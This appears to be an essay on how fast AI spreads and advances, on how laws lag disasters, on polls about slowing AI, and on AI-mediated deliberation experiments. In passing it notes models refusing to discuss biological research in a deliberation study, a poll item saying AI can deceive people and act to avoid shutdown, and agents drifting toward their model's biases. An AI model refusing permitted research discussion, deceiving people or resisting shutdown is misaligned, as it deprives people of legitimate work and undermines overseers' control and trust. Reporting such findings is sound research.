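A technology can arrive everywhere without people using it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues found the same for older technologies, though the gap in use seems to be narrowing for those invented since 2000. On average, developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that, for a typical technology, adoption levels varied about five times as much between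 countries as income per person did.

AI shows the same gap within a single country. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The personal computer had reached about 20 per cent three years after IBM launched its first model. Yet people used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of working hours.

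Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. About 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau in mid-2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. The figure nearly doubled later that year, when the bureau began asking about use in any business function.

Reorganising work takes longer than buying a tool. Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners first used a big electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

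Early studies of AI fit this pattern. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no measurable change in either and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 per cent. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Large effects on national output and employment had nevertheless not appeared by October. Programming is the main exception.

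There may therefore be more time to decide how AI reorganises most offices than one would guess from the number of users. But drift can begin before firms reorganise, because they are already deciding which junior staff to hire.

### Do laws wait for disasters?

Carpenter and Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulation follows tragedies. On this account, a dramatic event causes a public outcry, which makes elected officials act. According to the main rival account, capture theory, industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, as Marvel argued about the factory law of 1833.

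The US drug law of 1938 is an example. Under the 1906 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its predecessor could do little more than police what companies claimed about ingredients. By 1933 officials had assembled an exhibition of dangerous or worthless products that were legal to sell, and a reporter called it the American Chamber of Horrors. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the products included an eyelash dye that blinded a woman, a tonic containing radium and a useless "cure" for diabetes.

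A Senate subcommittee held hearings on a new bill in December 1933, and senators held more in 1934 and 1935. A House subcommittee spent 12 days on the subject in the summer of 1935, but the bill still did not pass.

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, without testing its safety. The company had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that it killed 71 adults and 34 children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so inspectors could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

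President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, less than a year after the poisoning and five years after the campaign for the bill began. Because of the disaster, the law also required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This partly fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, since reformers had a bill ready, but the most important drug provision was added in response to the crisis.

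On the four tests, officials had foreseen that unsafe products would injure people, and the law bound manufacturers and changed what they did, but it came too late for 105 people.

The 1938 law was already in place before the next disaster, however. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the law to keep asking for better evidence of safety. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in America. A rule that makes companies wait can therefore protect people from a product that nobody had imagined when the rule was written.

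Counting only the laws that followed disasters exaggerates how regularly disasters lead to laws. A fair test would also count disasters that produced no law and laws passed without a disaster, such as Britain's embryo research Act. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that earthquakes led to more policy change than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers were already organised to press for it. Countries can also respond to the same event in opposite ways. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022, while France kept most of its own.

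No study of delays in legislation seems to be as broad as Comin and Hobijn's work on adoption. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collected 14 histories of hazards. In one, British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned asbestos in 1999. But the agency was looking for lessons from late action, so its cases cannot show how late laws usually are.

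### Technologies that people declined to pursue

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, listed technologies that people had slowed or declined to pursue despite apparent reasons to want them. They include human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), new recreational drugs and, in many countries, nuclear power and genetically modified food. AI Impacts followed this with a research project on "resisted technological temptations".

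Grace's list of thirty examples shows that people don't always build what they can. It doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace was looking for successes and nobody has a list of the failures. Thirty successes would be a high rate if societies had seriously considered refusing 60 technologies, but a low one if they had considered refusing 6,000.

It is also hard to know whether restraint was the cause. Nuclear power slowed partly because it was expensive, and some abandoned technologies might never have worked. Few of the examples involve a rival who gained a clear advantage by going ahead, the situation Dafoe's argument is about. Some restraint was probably a mistake. Grace's examples include an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

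### The forecasting record

A society that wants to decide before a disaster needs forecasts. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, checked 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months mostly happened in six to 18 months.

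| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI reliably completes three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
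| Most members of the same panel | AI assists 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| Todd | 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

The researchers' estimate for mathematics was wrong by almost 28 years. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, and it did so more than a year before that date.

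Todd blames two errors for the forecasts that underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread test scores. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

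These misses are not fully independent, because anyone who expected the faster trend to end would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. The table may therefore show one large mistake several times. Eighteen months is also a short record, and a forecaster who learned from it to expect constant acceleration could make the opposite mistake.

### Forecasting effects as well as capabilities

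Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have only small effects on national output and employment by 2026. That was an easy forecast, since economies seldom change much in 18 months. These forecasters also underestimated what AI would be able to do. If they had known, many might have predicted larger economic effects and been wrong, so predicting AI's capabilities correctly would not necessarily have improved their forecasts of its effects on society.

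Radiology shows that AI can become good at a task without replacing the people who do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of diagnostic radiology places, as Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, regulators and insurers limit what software may do alone, and hospitals order more scans when scans can be read faster.

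AI developers have similar trouble foreseeing dangers. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might help people make biological weapons, but not how the risk would appear or how best to test for it. The company feared that an early law would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency rules instead. Amodei has an interest in this argument, because he runs Anthropic and such a law would have bound it, but the difficulty he describes is the one Collingridge identified.

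Events are harder to forecast the further away they are. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A law on AI in schools would need forecasts for ten years or more.

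AI may help with forecasting. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and AI systems also placed second and fifth. But legislators mostly need conditional forecasts, such as the number of young lawyers that firms would train if the law required a human to sign every contract. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because we can observe what happens with the law or without it, but not both.

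### How fast the frontier is moving

The newest evidence of speed comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed 13 of them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

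Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the model behind the first ChatGPT had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became capable of major work in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that the breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older pace, but less than five months at the pace of 2026.

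The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, which mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing and only partly credits automation. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

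Loss misses the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Loss can therefore stay almost the same while AI improves, and a sudden fall in loss may overstate how much the pace of progress has changed.

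METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this explanation (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), because the pace of OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, when AI could do little research, and Anthropic's doubled a year or so later. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have given each company a single jump. That would reduce the time available to respond, but not keep reducing it as continuing acceleration would.

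Tests can also overstate what AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Real tasks there were messier than test tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular projections implied.

### A century in a decade, or decades of diffusion

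William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They ask readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours, but leaders would think no faster. The argument depends on AI replacing human researchers in large numbers, so that research effort grows with computing power instead of population. It also requires that experiments, factories and regulators not become bottlenecks.

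Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that last condition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between developing new methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Each step takes time, and adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their examples include a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

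The results of 2026 support MacAskill and Moorhouse on the speed of research and Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of the economy. AI solved open problems in mathematics decades before most researchers expected it to, and has begun to contribute to its own development. But mathematics needs no factory, clinical trial or building permit, so AI should advance fastest there. AI's small effects on jobs and output are consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early part of a much faster change.

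The two sides often describe different effects. A model that finds flaws in widely used software can endanger banks and hospitals as soon as a few people have it, even if no bank or hospital has adopted AI. Amodei writes that this happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The time available to prepare for such dangers depends on when models are released, but how fast schools adopt AI determines how long there is to decide how it should change teaching.

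Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, takes a position between the two. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. A government that accepted these estimates could not assume it had until 2040.

### A timetable

Suppose a government begins in January 2027. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculated in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) that citizens' assemblies lasted 47 weeks on average from first meeting to last. Laws and treaties have no standard timeline, so the table uses a fast and a slow example of each, along with the EU's AI Act, which took just over three years from proposal to entry into force.

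For comparison, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and its next leading models 48 days later, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Process | Example and length | End, if it began in January 2027 | Releases in that time, at one every 48 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Average, 47 weeks | November 2027 | 7 |
| Fast statute | Australia's social media age limit, about 13 months from bill to effect | January 2028 | 8 |
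| Fast treaty | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, about 25 months from the start of formal talks to entry into force | February 2029 | 16 |
| Complex statute | EU AI Act, about 39 months | April 2030 | 25 |
| Slow statute | US drug law, about 54 months from first hearing to signature | Mid-2031 | 35 |
| Slow treaty | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, about 55 months from the first American draft to entry into force | Mid-2031 | 35 |

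The number of releases exaggerates the change, since many new models are only slightly better than the last, and one company's autumn is a small sample. METR's measure of task length gives another estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, could complete tasks that take 12 hours. On these figures, task length doubled about every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow about fivefold during an average citizens' assembly. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, so the growth could be between about fourfold and eightfold. Naam's evidence suggests that everyday work would change less.

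If a parliament waited for an assembly's advice and then took as long as the EU did, its law would take effect in early 2031. The parliament could save most of a year by drafting the bill while the assembly met.

Pachocki thinks a rush of discoveries about how to train AI could come as soon as 2027. The scenario *AI 2027* has AI surpassing the best human AI researchers around September 2027, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast. At that pace, AI would pass this point between the end of 2027 and the autumn of 2028. An assembly and a law passed at Australian speed could both finish by then if they ran in parallel, but no treaty in the table could. If Erdil's median is right, all of them could finish with more than eight years to spare.

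## Surveys and deliberation experiments: what people want from AI before and after discussing it

A citizens' assembly of average length would take up most of 2027, but a pollster can survey people about AI in a few days. American polls in 2026 found fairly consistently that most people wanted AI to develop more slowly. The polls are much less clear about what people would give up for a slower pace, or whether they would still want one after hearing the arguments on each side.

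### What Americans tell pollsters

On 8 October 2026 the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll on AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

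Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February, with "not sure" as an extra option. In its report *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent chose "too quickly", almost the same share as in the later poll. But only 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent too slow, while 16 per cent were unsure. People who are content with the pace may hold that view less firmly than those who are worried about it.

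Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

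In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from that year to check whether such results depend on the wording. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The surveys came from Pew (3,488 adults in June), Gallup and Bentley University (3,270 in May), Quinnipiac (1,397 in March), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320 in June and July) and Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post (2,545 in October).

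The gap between negative and positive views of AI depended on the answers offered. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle answer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent in the Ipsos survey called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, so almost everyone took a side.

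Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

Concern has grown since 2021, when 37 per cent told Pew they were more concerned than excited. The 2021 question included a short definition of AI, so the change in wording may account for some of the increase. But concern among young adults has continued to grow since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. It also reports that 71 per cent of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

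Quinnipiac asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38 per cent of respondents said they were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73 per cent believe there is a risk, though someone can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

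Answers to other questions suggest that a smaller group is seriously afraid. In the October Ipsos survey, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, whereas 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a September poll of 2,064 adults for the news organisation Politico, which used a different scale, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20 per cent saw a significant risk. Depending on the wording, between a third and two-fifths of Americans chose one of the stronger answers.

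Americans' attitudes to AI are not typical of the world. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 10 per cent thought it was positive, and most thought it was mixed. An American vote to slow AI down might therefore disappoint many people in other countries who use American models.

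### A campaign group's poll

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In its best-known results, 64 per cent wanted to wait before developing superhuman AI and only 5 per cent supported the status quo. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute released the poll together with its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. This connection is a reason to examine both figures closely, but not to dismiss the poll.

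The Future of Life Institute's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that the 64 per cent combines two groups. Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34 per cent would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent supported development, either through normal business processes or, for the 5 per cent the institute counts as supporting the status quo, "as quickly as possible". An AI company could reply that it is following normal business processes, in which case support for the status quo is closer to 16 per cent, still a small minority.

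Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI, which covered the enormous benefits supporters expected, the extreme risks critics warned of, and the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This gave them more to think about than most polls do, but they could not question the description or hear anyone dispute it.

The poll also tested what people knew about AI. Among those with the highest scores, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with the lowest. Worried people may have scored higher partly because they were worried, since the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and take action to avoid a shutdown. The gap therefore doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people more worried. People who described their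 own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually favourable to unrestricted development.

### How the options change the answer

Pollsters have asked about slowing AI in several ways. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters that contrasted caution with staying ahead of China. elbalad.news' *استطلاع* gives the full set of answers to Quinnipiac's question on the pace of AI.

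| Poll | Options | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64, 27, 8 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until evaluators can assess its safety, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30, 47, 14, 5 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks, continue, or don't know | 48, 31, 22 |
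| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | 64 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80, 20 |

Support for a pause ranges from 30 to 64 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect events between the polls, but the options offered clearly affect the results. When people could choose a slowdown, more chose it than a halt. The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both a pause and something milder. Some gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52 per cent of them also supported unrestricted development.

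CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The two views are compatible if China slows down too. These polls show that many Americans would like both countries to slow down, but not whether they would want the United States to do so alone.

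### Why a preference in a poll is not consent

Consent requires a decision that could have gone the other way, and poll respondents make no such decision. If 64 per cent of them say AI is developing too fast, companies can still continue at the same speed. Nor would respondents have consented to any particular use of AI if the same percentage had said it was developing too slowly.

Pollsters also seldom mention a policy's drawbacks when they ask about it. Quinnipiac did tell people that safety standards might slow AI down, but most of them wanted a slowdown anyway. A harder question would mention losses such as delayed treatments for a disease or a smaller pension fund. In Cincinnati, a proposal for speed governors seemed popular when people were signing petitions, but voters rejected it by a wide margin after a campaign about its drawbacks.

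The public also disagrees about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Each choice would lead to a different policy.

Using AI doesn't mean consenting to its wider effects. Half of the adults in the October Ipsos survey said AI was good for them personally, but a majority thought it was bad for society. Their position is much the same as that of the Skolt herders, who each had a good reason to buy a snowmobile.

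### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Participants answer a questionnaire before and after deliberating. They read briefing papers that advisers from opposing sides have checked, meet in moderated groups of about a dozen, and agree on questions for experts who disagree with one another. In the best versions, a control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating, because news in the weeks between them might also change people's minds.

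Deliberation can change opinions a great deal. Between 1996 and 1998, power companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls about energy. The average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Their answers didn't oblige them to pay more, but the participants had at least discussed what different sources of energy would cost.

In October 2023, Stanford University and Meta used the method to ask 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots. The participants met in online groups. Most accepted that chatbots could seem human, or use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. The questions were about how chatbots should behave, so the results are little evidence of how fast participants thought companies should build more capable AI.

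A deliberative poll also reaches very few people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss what Fishkin called a trilemma between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. An election achieves the first two. A deliberative poll achieves the last two, but only among a few hundred people. An online forum may get many people to think carefully, but organised groups can dominate it.

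### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper on an AI system meant to ease this trilemma. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based political legitimacy on reasoned discussion. The system helps a small group write a statement that all its members can support, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

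Each member first writes a short opinion. One language model turns these into possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each statement, and the system converts the predictions into rankings. It then simulates an election using the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and, if the majorities form a circle like the one in the bus town, gives priority to the larger majorities. Members then rank the leading statements themselves, write criticisms of the winner and choose between revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

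The voting rule can decide the result. Suppose the second model predicts that four members would rate statement A at 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement B at 5. A has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, and would win a majority vote. A rule that maximizes the least satisfied member's rating would choose B. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in using a voting rule, because people can inspect it and choose another. They prefer rankings to scores because a member could gain influence over an average by exaggerating.

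Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was modest, but the machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. The main results held up in a sample representative of the British population.

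In principle, the same system could combine the opinions of thousands of people, but the experiments tested small groups. A statement that five people can accept may be too vague to guide a law. Each participant still has to write an opinion and a criticism on every question, which limits how many questions one person can consider.

### Agents that deliberate for people

The latest experiments remove most of this work by giving each person an AI representative. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews someone and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, suggest that such agents could take part in far more discussions than people have time for, and could consider confidential information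 that a company or government would not make public.

The researchers began with simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions, these participants drafted rules for "swarms" of AI agents that work together. Some proposals were inventive, such as protecting an agent that reports another agent's misconduct, much as the law protects human whistleblowers. But the participants agreed too easily. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity, and almost any well-written statement satisfied them.

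To create a real conflict, the researchers gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. More money for one now meant less for another. The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one that person wanted:

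similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

#### What made an agent influential

The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions and randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, up to about 100 words, or to be less cooperative. Stating exact numbers also helped, and honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Whether an agent argued from logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

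Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on four rival models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. With so many discussions, the researchers could detect even small effects, so a talkative agent may have only a slight advantage in any one argument. But small advantages could accumulate if the same people had them in thousands of decisions.

#### The experiment with 746 people

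Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans from an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and party. Each took part in three procedures, in random order and on random topics.

| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated on the participant's behalf | 6.9 |
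| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

In all three, an AI system wrote the final budget. The name "direct discussion" is slightly misleading, because participants never spoke to another person. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among people, they split evenly, but they had not experienced a discussion among people.

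The researchers report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant. The 68 per cent figure matches a satisfaction questionnaire that participants answered after each procedure (0.26 of 0.38 standard deviations). The agents closed less of the gap on other measures. They closed about 58 per cent when participants compared the three procedures directly (0.33 of 0.57), and 40 per cent in ratings during the procedures (0.08 of 0.20).

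People also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after agents had debated for them. The 1.5-point difference suggests that people learn a little more by arguing for themselves. The two averages are harder to interpret, because some people would change their budgets even without discussion, and no group divided a budget twice without it.

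Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that it was "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more. This creates a problem similar to the prisoner's dilemma, because each person has a reason to ask for a stubborn, talkative agent, but if everyone does, nobody gains an advantage and agreement may be harder to reach. Participants seem to have recognised the danger, since 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

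### Objections to deliberation, and replies

#### Unequal voices

Critics of deliberation, including the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, have long argued that it favours people who are already powerful. Confident, educated people speak more, and others take them more seriously. Men often speak more than women. People with two jobs or small children may decline the invitation, so even a random sample can miss some of the people whose views are most needed.

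Organisers can pay participants, provide childcare and train moderators to draw out quiet members. Software can make participation even more equal. Anthis and colleagues gave every agent one message per round and hid the identities of the people they represented, so agents could not interrupt one another or defer to someone of higher status. But this created a new inequality, because people who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better model, could gain influence. A public system could give everyone the same model and a fixed number of words. The researchers propose "speaking budgets" but have not tested them.

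Cass Sunstein warned that people who already agree often become more extreme when they discuss an issue. Random selection reduces this danger by mixing people with different views. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a weekend of discussion. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. A citizens' assembly may still become more extreme if most of its members arrive with the same opinion, as they well might on the pace of AI.

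#### Framing by organisers

Whoever sets the question can limit the answer, as the Swedish parties did when they left permanent nuclear power off the ballot. In the experiments with agents, participants could move money between four priorities for AI safety but could not spend it on hospitals. Meta's forum asked how chatbots should behave. A campaign group could limit the answers in the opposite direction by asking only how long a pause should last.

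Fishkin's remedy is to have rival sides approve the briefing papers, which makes open bias less likely. It works less well if both sides share an assumption, for example that advanced AI is inevitable. Organisers could let participants add their own options, though this would take more time. They could also hold several panels with different briefings, and trust the recommendations more if the panels agreed.

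#### Influence of the mediating model

An AI mediator with a slight bias could tilt every discussion in a country in the same direction, whereas a biased human moderator affects only one room at a time. Earlier experiments give some reason to worry. Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2024 that language models assigned opposing political roles drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings as they debated. Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that groups of AI agents can develop a shared bias that no single agent showed.

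AI agents may also refuse to discuss some topics. Anthis and colleagues had to discard 53 discussions because models would not talk about biological research, which may be where AI policy matters most.

Tessler and colleagues reply that designers can build fairness into the system by using an explicit voting rule and by checking how the models reach their predictions. Participants provide another safeguard, since they can criticise a statement and vote against it. This protection is stronger in the Habermas Machine than in a system where only agents deliberate. But participants can reject only the statements they see, and most would never notice that a model had left out a better one.

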